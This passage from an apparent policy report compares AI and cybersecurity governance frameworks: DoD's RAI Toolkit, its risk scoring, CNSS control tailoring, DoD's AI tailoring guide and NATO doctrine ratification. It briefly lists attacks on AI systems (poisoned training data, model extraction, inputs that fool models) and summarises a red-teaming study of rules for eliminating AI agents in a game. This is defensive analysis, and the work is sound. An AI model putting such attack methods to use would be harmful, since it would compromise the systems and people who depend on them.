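The US Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* names three main sources for the Toolkit. One is a set of guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The other two are civilian: NIST's AI framework and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for addressing ethical concerns in system design.

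The US Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)* describes how its staff read each ethical principle closely and asked what activity or tool would satisfy each part of it. The "governable" principle, for instance, requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The staff matched this with tools that estimate whether a system is competent to judge a given case, such as tools that flag data unlike its training data. Where no tool existed, they had found a gap to fill. They also surveyed the market for leading tools and assessments, which could turn up useful measures that nobody would have derived from the principles.

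A project team works through the Toolkit with an assessment called SHIELD, which has six steps:

1. Set foundations: find the laws, policies and principles that apply, and write down possible harms and opportunities as short "statements of concern".
2. Hone operationalizations: decide how to measure whether the project is meeting the principles and dealing with the concerns.
3. Improve and innovate: use tools and other measures to reduce the problems.
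4. Evaluate status: test how far the project has succeeded.
5. Log for traceability: check the records and share the lessons.
6. Detect: monitor the system continuously for declining performance.

DoD recommends that a team deal with questions labelled "gate" before moving to the next stage. It expects projects to define some of the measures and thresholds for these questions, because the projects have the relevant expertise. So DoD filled in much of what NIST had left open and passed the rest to its projects.

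Most of DoD's additions concern law, staff and decision rights. It based the ethical principles on the US Constitution, the federal statutes governing the armed forces, the law of war and existing treaties. Each item in the Toolkit is labelled with who is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed, using roles that DoD adapted from its own classification of cyber jobs. Teams can also reuse the paperwork in reviews that DoD already mandates. For example, its directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show how they will stay consistent with the ethical principles.

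DoD changed the tools much less. Most of the 70 or more tools on its list were standard open-source products from industry. DoD planned to replace many of them with its own, and warned that listing a tool did not mean endorsing it. This was a reasonable start, but a team could follow a defence process while testing its system with tools that nobody had designed with an enemy in mind.

#### Scoring risks with DAGR

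The US Department of Defense's main addition on risk is its *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR). The guide extends PEST, a business checklist of political, economic, social and technological factors, by adding sustainability and operational factors, such as combat and the way people interact with machines. It calls the six factors STOPES. It advises teams to deal with problems in data first, then infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally the operation of the model, because a team can't expect to control the later risks if it has neglected the earlier ones.

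DoD also tells teams to use the seven qualities of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework alongside its own five principles. This adds at least one topic, privacy, that DoD's principles don't mention.

Assessors score each risk by its probability and its consequences. DoD's published examples fit a simple product of two four-point scales:

risk score = probability (1 to 4) × consequence (1 to 4)

A risk that is likely and would have extreme consequences scores 12. If the team makes it very unlikely, the score falls to 4. Assessors then add up the scores within each factor. Where one system depends on another, they also add part of the second system's total to the first's. In DoD's example, the strength of the dependency is 30% and the second system has a social total of 7, so the first system's social total rises by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1.

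DoD lets the decision maker set the acceptable level of risk. In one of its examples, every risk must score below 6, the total for each factor must be below 30, and there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment. If a system does not meet its limits, the team should refer the decision to a higher authority.

Anyone borrowing this method should check the probability scale, because "very unlikely" covers everything up to about 20%. An extreme harm therefore scores 4, within the limit of 6, whether its probability is one in five or one in a million. The example's ban on any risk to people would stop a system that might kill someone by accident. Hardly any weapon could meet that ban, so a weapons project would need another rule. The totals also depend on how finely assessors divide the risks. Splitting one risk that scores 4 into two that each score 4 doubles its contribution to the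 total, although the danger is the same.

DoD says DAGR's questions are a guide to thinking, not criteria for approving or rejecting a system, so these faults are less serious. An organisation that borrowed only the arithmetic could easily leave out that warning.

#### What became of the Toolkit

The Toolkit was voluntary and had no legal or policy authority of its own. Procurement is one way to give such a document force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) concluded that military procurement can put responsible-AI commitments into practice, but only if states design it to do so. DoD planned to add standard contract language to the Toolkit and to work with NIST during 2024 to develop DAGR into a full risk management framework.

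Johnson, DoD's chief of responsible AI, was still promoting the Toolkit in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a set of slides posted in September 2025. The slides described a shorter version for rapid deployment and a mapping to NIST's framework, IEEE 7000 and the military's system safety standard. They also listed gaps in the AI assurance workforce among the conditions DoD faced, so even DoD may not have had all the staff its process called for.

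In January 2026 the department, by then also known as the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes the strategy as making AI a central pillar of national power. It is unclear what happened to the Toolkit after that. A voluntary document can lapse without being withdrawn if its owners stop updating it and managers stop asking for it. The House and Senate armed services committees both included instructions to develop AI governance frameworks in their versions of the 2026 defence bill, so DoD might write a successor even if it has abandoned the Toolkit.

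### Responsibility in different military contexts

DoD wrote its five principles to cover both combat and office work. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue that principles this general give operators too little guidance and someone has to specify them for each kind of operation. They write about NATO's principles for responsible AI, but the argument applies equally to DoD's.

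Two systems can both count as transparent even if the operators of one would have little use for the other's methods. An underwater vehicle looking for mines works with noisy data and may have to decide in real time, so its operators need confidence levels and explanations that they can understand immediately. A satellite's path is much more predictable, and its operators usually have hours or days to decide whether to avoid a piece of debris, so they can use detailed records and audits before and after the manoeuvre.

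Meerveld and Lindelauf sort operations by domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), by five types of activity, such as offensive operations with physical force, and by three phases of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war. This gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts. To fill them in, they propose structured discussions among operators, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers, and a database of AI incidents. The peer-reviewed account of the scheme is *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025).

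The general argument seems right, but the 75 contexts may not be the best way to divide things up. The contrast between sea and space depends on how noisy the data is, how long operators have and how serious a mistake would be, and all of these vary within a domain. A slow survey of the seabed may have more in common with satellite work than with a mine hunt. An army that borrows a framework could ask about noise, time and consequences directly, and use the list of contexts to check that it hasn't forgotten any operations. Covering every context separately would also be a lot of work. Specifying just the four principles that Meerveld and Lindelauf name as examples would take 300 decisions, although they do allow for combining contexts.

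It is harder to tell whether a change specifies how a requirement applies in the new setting or exempts the setting from it. Meerveld and Lindelauf say that weapons in high-intensity combat demand full human control. Cyber defence often moves too fast for a person to oversee every action, so accountability shifts to the design of the software and to strategic oversight. This is plausible, but an army could use the same reasoning to excuse any system that acts too fast for its operators to follow. It would help to write down what the original requirement achieved, for instance that a person could stop a mistaken action before it did harm, and to insist that the replacement achieves the same. Software that defends a power grid might be allowed to act alone if it can take only steps that engineers can quickly reverse.

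Osonde Osoba's *AI governance for military decision making* (2025) proposes a minimum standard for everyone, adapting private-sector governance practice to military organisations that help decide whether to use force. Osoba argues that AI will make these organisations more complex and that there are few clear precedents for governing them. Osoba thinks adopting a standard could build a culture of accountability, in which people combine technical knowledge with the judgement they need to apply contested ideas. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, explain that Osoba also sees this as a way to keep national security decisions subject to international norms.

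A common minimum is compatible with Meerveld and Lindelauf's argument if it covers procedure. Every unit can name an accountable person and keep records, even if the records contain different things at sea and in space. But private-sector standards make their own assumptions, and at least two look doubtful in defence:

- Outsiders can often check a company. Its regulators, auditors, courts and customers all have some power over it, while secrecy keeps most outsiders away from a decision to go to war. A military version would need inspectors with security clearance.
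- A company has a single management that can settle disagreements. Erskine and Miller observe that the US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, often rivals, which may each build their own AI systems. A president could receive conflicting recommendations from systems that all comply with the standard.

Osoba's strategic claims are hypotheses, so it is too early to say how much a military would gain from such a standard.

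### A rail operator and a military toolkit

Learning the local facts is often the hardest part of the check, because the people who know them have never written them down. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to collect them. A team reads the organisation's documents and talks to the people who will use the system, answer for it or be affected by it. The team then turns their concerns into things that can be measured and works out how the system might cause each effect. It records the results in a short "context brief", along with which questions a computer test can answer and which require watching people at work.

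The example is an imaginary, publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees. It wants to buy an AI tool that ranks applicants for controller jobs across 20 regions, with a chatbot that answers questions about candidates. The context brief records heavy volumes of applications, time pressure, little insight into how the tool works and a growing habit of trusting whoever it ranks highest. It also lists unknowns, such as how often screeners overrule the ranking and whether anyone records this.

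Holmes and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The imaginary case can't show how office politics, deadlines and budgets would affect the work, and it covers only one high-risk part of the public sector. Many organisations lack the skills to run the interviews, and their documents may be incomplete or out of date. Measures of things like over-reliance are still immature.

Suppose this operator borrows DoD's Toolkit, which is more detailed than NIST's framework. This choice is unlikely, but the two settings differ so much that DoD's assumptions are easy to see.

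Most of the principles still apply, but the one on fairness needs new wording. DoD commits to minimising unintended bias. Employment law in many countries forbids employers to put certain groups at an unjustified disadvantage, intentionally or not, so the operator should use the legal test.

DAGR's scoring fits less well. It suits a harm that either happens to a project or doesn't, but a hiring tool can repeat the same harm with each applicant. If the operator receives 2,000 applications a year and the tool wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, 200 people are harmed each year, yet 10% falls within DoD's "very unlikely" band. The operator should instead limit the rate of wrong rejections, overall and for each group. It can estimate the rate by asking screeners to judge a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the ranking.

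The operator also has less access to its system than many DoD projects have to theirs. It may have to drop tools that examine the model and write a contract that requires the vendor to provide test results. Screeners' habit of trusting top-ranked candidates needs a separate control, such as having them read some applications before they see the scores.

After going through all eight parts, the operator might record its decisions like this:

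| Part | Kept | Changed or added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Review from first proposal to everyday use | Questions for the vendor of a finished product | Questions about designing and training a model |
| Principles | Responsible, traceable, reliable, governable | "Equitable" follows employment law | Basis in the law of war |
| List of risks | Social, technological and economic factors | Over-reliance, lost skills, blame shifted to frontline staff | Combat and international relations |
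| Thresholds | Referring unacceptable risks upwards | Limits on the rate of wrong rejections | Adding scores into totals |
| Controls | Ability to switch the tool off | Screeners read some applications before seeing scores | Tools that need access to the model |
| Evidence required | The six SHIELD steps | Observation of screeners, a record of overruled rankings | Paperwork for weapons reviews |
| Decision rights | Labels for who is responsible and accountable | A named manager who can suspend the tool | DoD's job categories |
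| Update rules | Regular revision | Review each year and after every vendor update | Reliance on DoD for new versions |

### Test results from another setting

Frameworks often come with test results, and Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, gives a good reason not to borrow those along with the framework. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or stressing a system to find its weaknesses. Chen applied this to the rules under which several AI agents work together, changing one rule at a time and keeping everything else the same.

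In Chen's game, three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to give to a common fund. If the fund falls short of its target, a rule determines which agents are eliminated. Elimination stands in for shutting down or restricting an agent in a real system. Chen tested five rules in 228 combinations of resources and targets, with seven commercial models, for 33,924 games in total. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the rules and four of the models.

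| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone | The poorest agent each round | The richest agent each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 15% | 22% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same game. Someone who had seen only the Gemini results would therefore choose the worst rule for Claude Haiku 4.5. A result from one model could be badly wrong for another even when the setting is the same.

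A fix that worked in one version of the game partly failed in another. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions named it as the one at risk. Deleting that sentence cut the rate to 22%, though the consequences stayed the same. Over three rounds without the sentence, the poorest agent was eliminated 65% of the time, because the agents could work out the hidden rule by watching who disappeared.

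Chen concludes that an organisation should reuse the procedure in a new deployment, but not the numbers. Chen also recommends rerunning the tests with the organisation's own models and conditions, and again whenever the model, instructions, resources or rule changes. The experiments strongly support not reusing the numbers, at least for this game. Reusing the procedure is a proposal, since Chen did not rerun it in a working deployment. The game was very simple, with three agents that could not talk to each other and only one kind of loss, and newer models may behave differently.

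One warning that did hold across all seven models was that eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 combinations. Borrowed results may therefore be more useful for deciding what to test first than for predicting what the tests will find. An organisation that runs several AI agents together could reasonably start by checking whether any of its rules single out the weakest one, even though it can't use Chen's figures to predict how much harm to expect.

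## Tailoring a list of security controls

Once an organisation knows which of a framework's assumptions fail in its own setting, it has to change the text so that other people can see what it changed and why. The US military has the most detailed procedure for this. It starts from NIST's civilian catalogue of security controls, default baselines and Risk Management Framework. The Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI framework of almost the same name, has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

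The main military changes are in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually called CNSSI 1253. Its publisher, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), sets security rules for US government computers used in intelligence, military command and similar work. The committee adopts NIST's documents, lists its main differences from them, and tells agencies to follow its version where the two disagree.

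### From ratings to an approved system

Suppose an air force wants a tool that predicts which aircraft parts are about to fail. A leak would reveal which aircraft are out of service, so the air force rates confidentiality as moderate. A corrupted prediction could leave a worn part in a flying aircraft, so integrity is high. If the tool stops working, mechanics can go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule, so availability is low. Under the CNSS rules, the tool would go through these steps:

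1. **Categorise.** Each information owner rates its own information, even if another organisation runs the system. The system takes the highest rating for each of the three properties and keeps the three apart, giving M-H-L here.
2. **Take the baseline.** The system's owner takes the controls that match the three ratings, plus a privacy baseline that applies to every system.
3. **Apply overlays.** These are ready-made sets of changes for particular technologies, threats or kinds of information.
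4. **Remove, replace or add controls.** The owner may remove a control if the risk it addresses doesn't exist. If the risk exists but the control won't work on this system, the owner can use a compensating control, which gives similar protection by other means.
5. **Record the decisions.** The owner writes each one into the system's security plan, with a reason based on risk.
6. **Obtain authorisation.** An authorising official, who accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf, approves the plan. Engineers then put the controls in place, assessors test them, and the official decides whether the system may operate.

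CNSS does not let an owner change a rating to get a longer or shorter list of controls. If the list doesn't suit the system, the owner has to change the list openly in step 4.

An owner also can't remove a control for lack of money or staff. The control still applies, and the owner has to record the gap. Otherwise, an organisation could use its own weakness to justify less protection. The drawback is that the organisations least able to carry out the controls have the most gaps to document.

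### What the two rules select

Under the civilian rule, the maintenance tool's one high rating is enough to give it the largest baseline. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online listing of the catalogue, shows 370 controls in that baseline, including enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control). Forty-six of them deal with access control.

CNSS instead links each control to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or to more than one of them, and combines the lists:

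selected controls = confidentiality at moderate ∪ integrity at high ∪ availability at low ∪ privacy baseline

The symbol ∪ means that a control is included if it appears in any of the lists. CNSS expects this method to give a closer fit and leave less tailoring to do afterwards.

The effect is visible in the part of the access control family from AC-1 to AC-20(3), which covers matters such as user accounts, privileges, remote access and wireless networks, and contains 44 of the 46 civilian controls. The table gives the counts for the maintenance tool and for the weather service from earlier, whose only high rating was for availability. It treats both as if the CNSS rules applied to them.

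| System | Civilian rule | Dropped by CNSS | Added by CNSS | CNSS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance tool (M-H-L) | 44 | 0 | 13 | 57 |
| Weather service (L-M-H) | 44 | 3 | 12 | 53 |

Three controls that matter mainly for secrecy or accuracy come off the weather service's list. One limits the power of wireless antennas so that signals don't carry further than they need to. Under the civilian rule, the service has to apply this control, or justify leaving it out, only because pilots need the forecasts to be available. No access controls come off the maintenance tool's list, because its high integrity rating already requires almost all of them. Its low availability rating should reduce the work elsewhere, for instance on standby sites.

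In both cases CNSS adds more controls than it drops, so the military list is longer. The additions come from CNSS's assumptions about the setting. It accepts NIST's assumptions and also assumes that national security organisations contain insider threats, that skilled and persistent attackers are targeting their systems and may already be inside, and that these systems need good practices beyond NIST's. These counts cover only part of one of the catalogue's 20 families, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

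CNSS gives a reason for every control it adds, so an owner can question the addition later. "Insider threat" gives the owner something to check. "NSS Best Practice", which is all or part of the reason for seven of the 13 controls added to the maintenance tool, is less useful. CNSS defines a best practice as an accepted way of dealing with an identified risk, but the label doesn't identify the risk. An owner who wants to remove one of these controls has to work out what it was for.

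CNSS also sets values that NIST leaves to each organisation. Agencies must disable expired accounts within 72 hours, lock idle screens after at most 30 minutes, and limit each account to three sessions at a time. An organisation may set its own values only if they are at least as strict. This reduces each organisation's freedom but should make it easier for one to trust another's system, since both must meet the same minimum standards.

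### Overlays and a shorter list for buildings

Baselines describe a typical system and deliberately leave some situations out. The CNSS baselines, for example, do not cover classified information or links between networks at different security levels. Overlays fill these gaps. NIST publishes guidance on writing overlays so that a community with similar systems can customise a baseline together.

Each overlay opens with questions that determine whether it applies. The maintenance tool would probably need a privacy overlay even though it deals with aircraft parts, because it logs which mechanic did what and the air force would use those logs to hold people accountable. If one overlay adds a control that another removes, the authorising official and the senior privacy official settle the conflict with the owners.

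The U.S. Air Force's *Civil Engineer Control Systems (CECS) Baseline Security Controls* (2024) does a similar job for the control systems in the service's buildings and facilities. The official who authorises these systems had applied 47 baseline controls to them since 2018. The 2024 memorandum replaced these with six lists, which depend on how a system is connected as well as on its rating:

| Type of control system | Low | Moderate | High |
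|---|---|---|---|
| No IT components | 34 | – | – |
| Stand-alone | 82 | 90 | 97 |
| Connected to the COIN v2 network | 189 | 195 | – |

Connecting a low-rated system to the network adds 107 controls, while raising a stand-alone system from low to high adds only 15. The difference makes sense because an attacker can reach a system with no outside connection only by being on site or getting someone else to carry in an infected device. The controls on remote access, for instance, appear only in the lists for connected systems.

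Unusually, the Air Force began with a short list of controls and lengthened it after more than five years' experience. Szulanski and Winter would have advised it to copy the full baseline first and cut it later. According to the memorandum, the Air Force added controls because the organisation had become mature enough for them. Starting with a short list is a sensible way to build up a weak organisation, but it is hard to reconcile with the current CNSS ban on leaving controls out for lack of resources.

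The Air Force also removed administrative controls that did little to harden the systems, and relied on protections the systems inherit from elsewhere. The authorising official expected that, after a transition, the new lists would mean no more work for the bases than the old one. That looks optimistic for a connected system that went from 47 controls to 195.

### Recording deviations

A deviation can leave traces in two places. The security plan describes the controls and gives the reason for each change. The plan of action and milestones lists risks that remain open, so that someone can follow them until they are closed. Here is how the maintenance tool's owner might record three decisions:

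| Decision | Reason | Where the owner records it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop controls on wireless access | The server has no wireless equipment | Security plan |
| Have a supervisor check the list of accounts every day | The software can't manage accounts automatically | Security plan, as a compensating control |
| Run the tool before checking where its training data came from | The supplier hasn't provided the records | Security plan and plan of action |

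The first decision leaves no risk and the second probably leaves little, but the third leaves a real risk because someone could have tampered with the data. CNSS therefore requires an owner who omits a control without replacing it to record the omission and its risks in both documents.

Keeping the two records separate helps the authorising official, because the plan for a large system may contain hundreds of reasonable changes, and a dangerous omission could easily get lost among them. But the plan of action protects people only if somebody fixes the listed problems, or if the official is willing to shut down a system whose owner keeps postponing the repairs.

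### DoD's tailoring guide for AI

The idea of giving AI its own list of controls is older than DoD's guide. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) pointed out that NIST's catalogue contained about 1,000 detailed cybersecurity controls while AI had nothing comparable, and recommended a similar catalogue for the most advanced AI. It also suggested three ways of looking at risk, based on the kinds of work an organisation must do, the stages of a system's life, and attackers' methods. NIST began a related project in August 2025, when it proposed overlays to its catalogue for generative and predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers.

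The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) combines all three approaches. The first version came out in July 2024, and this second version a year later. It covers AI systems that DoD or its contractors operate. Systems already in use don't have to comply retroactively, but DoD wants their owners to apply the guide during updates and yearly reviews. The guide builds on the CNSS baselines, which DoD has required its organisations to use since October 2023, whether or not a system counts as a national security system.

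DoD took most of its threats from ATLAS, a public database of methods for attacking AI systems. The non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, drawing on real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. DoD also interviewed its own experts. It sorted the threats by stage and listed controls for each stage. The table gives some examples.

| Stage | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|
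| Design and buying | Tampering with data, hardware or a model before it arrives | Records of where components came from, reviews of suppliers |
| Development | Poisoned training data, theft of the data to build a copy of the model | Limited privileges, integrity checks on software |
| Deployment and use | Inputs that fool the model, queries that extract it | Checks on inputs, filters on outputs |
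| Monitoring | Floods of junk data, inputs that run up costs | Continuous monitoring, scans for weaknesses |

DoD links each group of threats to a general remedy, such as securing the training environment, and lists controls separately for the whole stage, without saying which control deals with which threat. An owner who wants to remove a control therefore has to work out which threats removing it would leave open, and the deployment stage alone has 23. DoD calls the lists a starting point and lets stakeholders choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible. "Feasible" is a looser test than the CNSS rule, under which difficulty isn't a reason to remove a control.

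#### What a model can inherit

DoD divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that runs it, and marks whether each control applies to one or both. Of the 15 controls for design and buying, three apply only to the infrastructure, six only to the model and six to both.

A model can inherit some protection from its infrastructure. If a maintenance tool's model runs on a server in a locked room, and the server logs everyone who signs in, the model's developers don't need to add their own lock and log. But these controls can't protect the model from poisoned training data if the damage happened before the model reached the server. The developers therefore need to know exactly which protections the server provides.

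Only the infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate. The model goes through a security assessment, and the team adds the results to the evidence for the whole system. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one. This saves a lot of time when developers often retrain a model. However, a new model may behave very differently on the same server, so the arrangement depends on a good assessment and on the official's willingness to demand a new authorisation.

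DoD states that authorising officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. A maintenance tool that misses failing parts because its developers trained it badly could therefore pass the security process. DoD refers users to the Responsible AI Toolkit for questions of performance, but the Toolkit's status has been unclear since early 2026. Ee and colleagues also distinguished attacks on AI models from harm people do with them, and wanted ATLAS to cover both. DoD's guide deals mainly with attacks on models.

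#### The limits on tailoring

DoD says tailoring doesn't allow an organisation to skip steps in the process or accept "unmanageable risks". System owners must document deviations in the security plan and use the plan of action to track and close any unmitigated risks.

Both limits are less strict than they sound. DoD doesn't define "unmanageable", and each of its organisations sets its own risk tolerance. A system with skipped steps can still operate if its owner lists the deficiencies in the plan of action and the official grants only a limited authorisation, with conditions. An official who documents the reasons can also allow the use of a model with serious weaknesses that nobody has been able to fix, or accept an AI system without monitoring. In practice, the limits determine who must agree to a risk and what that person must sign, more than which risks the organisation may take.

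This may be reasonable for a military, which sometimes needs an imperfect system immediately. It also means that the procedure's strictness depends on its authorising officials.

### Delay, box-ticking and repeated approvals

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), which runs the procedure, said that the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual processes. It said this left defence systems vulnerable to sophisticated enemies and slowed the delivery of secure equipment.

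Rachel Bondi, a technology official at the Navy's information warfare command, described much of the process as "check the box" in Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026). Bondi compared it to inspecting whether a building is up to code, and wanted to automate most of it so that staff could concentrate on what Bondi called firefighting. The measurements Bondi's office cares most about are how quickly defenders can detect an enemy in a system, remove the enemy, and return the system to normal.

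An organisation can't answer those questions by counting completed controls. An intruder in a system with all 57 of the access controls above might still go unnoticed for a month. But the three measurements can't replace the controls, because they mostly show how well an organisation copes after an attacker has got in. An organisation also needs enough real intrusions or realistic exercises to take these measurements.

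In *Outpaced*, a report for CSET, Carroll (2026) calls the federal compliance process a major barrier between advanced American technology and the troops who need it, and notes that people describe the authorisation process as ineffective, slow and duplicative. The duplication is surprising, since CNSS lists among the aims of the shared framework reciprocity, meaning that one agency accepts another's assessment.

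Several of DoD's own rules make reciprocity difficult. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so one office can properly reject a risk that another accepted. It also needs the other office's evidence, and DoD warns that failing to share evidence will hold back the wide use of AI.

A cloud service that has passed FedRAMP, the government-wide security review, can handle DoD's public information without another full review. To handle information that isn't public, it has to meet extra controls that DoD added.

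Some of this repetition is useful. If the air force lent its maintenance tool to a squadron at a remote base with few spare parts, losing the tool might ground aircraft. The low rating for availability would no longer be right, so the squadron should reassess it. Repeating a test would be wasteful only if the result couldn't have changed, such as a scan of the same software in the same configuration.

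It is hard to say how serious the problems are. The department published no figures with its criticism on how long approvals took or how often one office refused another's approvals. Some of the critics were officials who wanted to replace the process, so their complaints are better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it did.

### The replacement

The department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on 24 September 2025. It has five phases and ten principles, which include automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and "critical controls", meaning the controls that matter most to security. The diagram in DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* fits the old seven steps inside the new phases:

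| New phase | Old steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | The team chooses requirements for function, security and survival under attack |
| Build | Implement | Engineers put the requirements in place |
| Test | Assess | Testers look for weaknesses, and attack high-risk systems on purpose |
| Onboard | Authorise | A cybersecurity provider reviews the risk and accepts the system fully or with restrictions |
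| Operations | Monitor | Staff watch dashboards and alerts |

Tailoring stays in the first phase, so the earlier stages look familiar. The larger change comes after approval. An assessment under the old framework mostly described a system at one moment, while the new framework is meant to use automated data to keep the authorisation under review for as long as the system runs. It also gives a watch officer at the cybersecurity provider the authority to disconnect a dangerous system without waiting for the next formal review, which could matter more than the new list of phases.

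If the department named a short list of critical controls that nobody may remove, owners could tailor the rest much more freely. It didn't name the critical controls in its announcement.

Progress since then has been slow. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, reported in late 2025 that the policy consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic. It also reported that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and its funding. The policy contained typing errors, which led some readers to think the department had rushed it. In February 2026, Federal News Network reported that DoD still hadn't released its update to the old framework and that Bondi's command was sending in suggestions.

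*DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) describes the minimum requirements that the US Department of War set in July 2026 for cybersecurity service providers, whose work also covers AI systems. Providers must monitor networks continuously, triage an incident within 72 hours and report it to US Cyber Command within 24 hours. The memorandum took effect immediately and expires in July 2028.

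In August 2026, almost a year after the announcement, Carroll still described the old framework as governing authorisation. An organisation that wants to borrow the American procedure now could reasonably copy the steps up to the security plan, since the new design phase keeps them, and wait for more detail before adopting the arrangements for approval and monitoring.

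## Adding national rules to allied military doctrine

NATO can only encourage its 32 member countries to adopt an allied doctrine, and each country decides whether to do so. By contrast, a US agency that tailors NIST's controls answers to an official who can stop its system from operating. Because NATO has no such authority over its members' armed forces, it needs a procedure that lets a country accept most of a text and openly refuse the rest.

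### How NATO writes doctrine

NATO gives each joint publication to a custodian, such as a member country, which takes charge of writing or revising it. A revision goes through these stages:

1. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops NATO's future forces, asks members and commands what needs to change. It turns the answers into a written task for the custodian, in about 210 days.
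2. The custodian's team has up to 180 days to write a first full draft.
3. Members comment, normally on no more than two drafts. They have 90 days for each, and the custodian needs further time to settle the comments.
4. Members spend 30 days checking a nearly final version for contradictions with NATO's other doctrine.
5. Each member decides within 120 days whether to ratify.

With two drafts, the time limits add up to about 1,000 days, or two and three-quarter years. If forces need guidance sooner, NATO's strategic commands can issue interim guidelines, which they cancel once formal doctrine covers the subject.

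Disagreements are easier to settle in stage 3 than later. In an invented NATO example of how comments work, a draft allows countries to move data on USB sticks. The United States objects because its security policy forbids them, and asks for a rule that everyone use CDs. The custodian instead writes that countries will follow the security policy of the computer system they are using. Every country can accept that wording, but it gives a multinational team less guidance on how to move a file.

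### Ratification and reservations

A standardization agreement, or STANAG, records which countries will apply a publication. NATO's *Standardization* defines it as an agreement to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". A country can give one of six answers, which Myriounis (2018), in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation*, explained from experience as a Greek standardization manager:

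| Answer | What the country undertakes |
|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | To apply the whole text by a stated date |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | To apply it by a stated date, apart from the parts it names |
| Ratifying, future implementation | To apply the whole text, but with no date yet |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | To apply it apart from the parts it names, with no date yet |
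| Not ratifying | Nothing, because it objects or is unable to apply the text |
| Not participating | Nothing, because it lacks the relevant forces or has no interest |

To enter a reservation, a country describes the part it will not apply, or will not apply in full, and submits this with its answer. The custodian records the reservation at the front of the publication, where allies can see it. A country can also attach a comment, but NATO doesn't allow comments to limit what the country will do.

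Greece works out its answer in roughly four steps. Its staff ask whether the country has the relevant capability, whether it really needs to work with allies in that area, what adoption would mean for doctrine, training, budgets and law, and whether they can give a date for adoption. If they can solve only some of the problems, Greece ratifies with reservations. This resembles the check on assumptions described earlier, except that Greece also sends the result to its allies.

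NATO can publish doctrine before every member has responded. It used to require all members except Iceland, which has no army, to ratify its top-level doctrine. In 2019 it lowered the requirement to 75%, which is 24 of today's 32 members. Under the rules in NATO (2022), once enough members have ratified, the standardization office gives members ten working days to object and treats silence as consent. Members that missed the deadline must still answer, and any member may change its answer later. Publication therefore means that enough members agreed and none objected at the end, but not that all of them will use the doctrine.

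### What countries do after ratifying

Countries are supposed to report when they have put a publication into practice. Slides by NATO (2020) list 11 publications on joint doctrine and related procedures, each with between 5 and 14 implementation reports. The average was 9.5, when NATO had about 30 members. Even a 2008 publication on moving forces to and from an operation had only 14.

Some countries may have applied the doctrine without reporting it, so these figures don't measure how many did. They do show that NATO often didn't know whether a country had applied it. Participation in the drafting was also uneven. In 2018, each of the six boards that oversee military standards had between four and eleven allies that missed more than half its meetings.

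NATO also lacks a good measure of how well its forces work together. Deni, MacLeod and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO*, found that NATO members collect large amounts of data at exercises but have no standard format for comparing them. The British Army developed and tested an assessment tool, then stopped for lack of resources. The US Army has its own tool, but Deni and colleagues concluded that NATO may have to build one from scratch.

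Artillery ammunition is the clearest example of how reservations weaken a shared standard. Reuters reported, in a story carried by ThePrint, that 14 countries had reserved the right to deviate from NATO's standard for artillery shells. At most 18 of the 32 members had therefore accepted it in full. In 343 of the 496 possible pairs of allies, at least one country had kept the right to make a different shell.

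The 155mm shells still fit all the howitzers, but crews must enter the type of shell or risk missing the target. Differences between the shells also split the market and slowed supplies while Ukraine was firing shells much faster than its allies could make them.

Total costs are harder to establish. In slides, Myriounis puts the cost of interoperability at up to 40% of the budget for buying and maintaining equipment, but gives no source or method. And because the figure is for making forces compatible, it can't be used to estimate what an individual reservation costs.

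Differences in doctrine may be harder to notice than differences in shells. Deni and colleagues give the example of allies with different expectations about who can authorise a strike. An officer might block an attack that the operation's rules allow, or approve one that the rules forbid. With a reservation on this point, the allies would at least know about the difference beforehand.

### The British method

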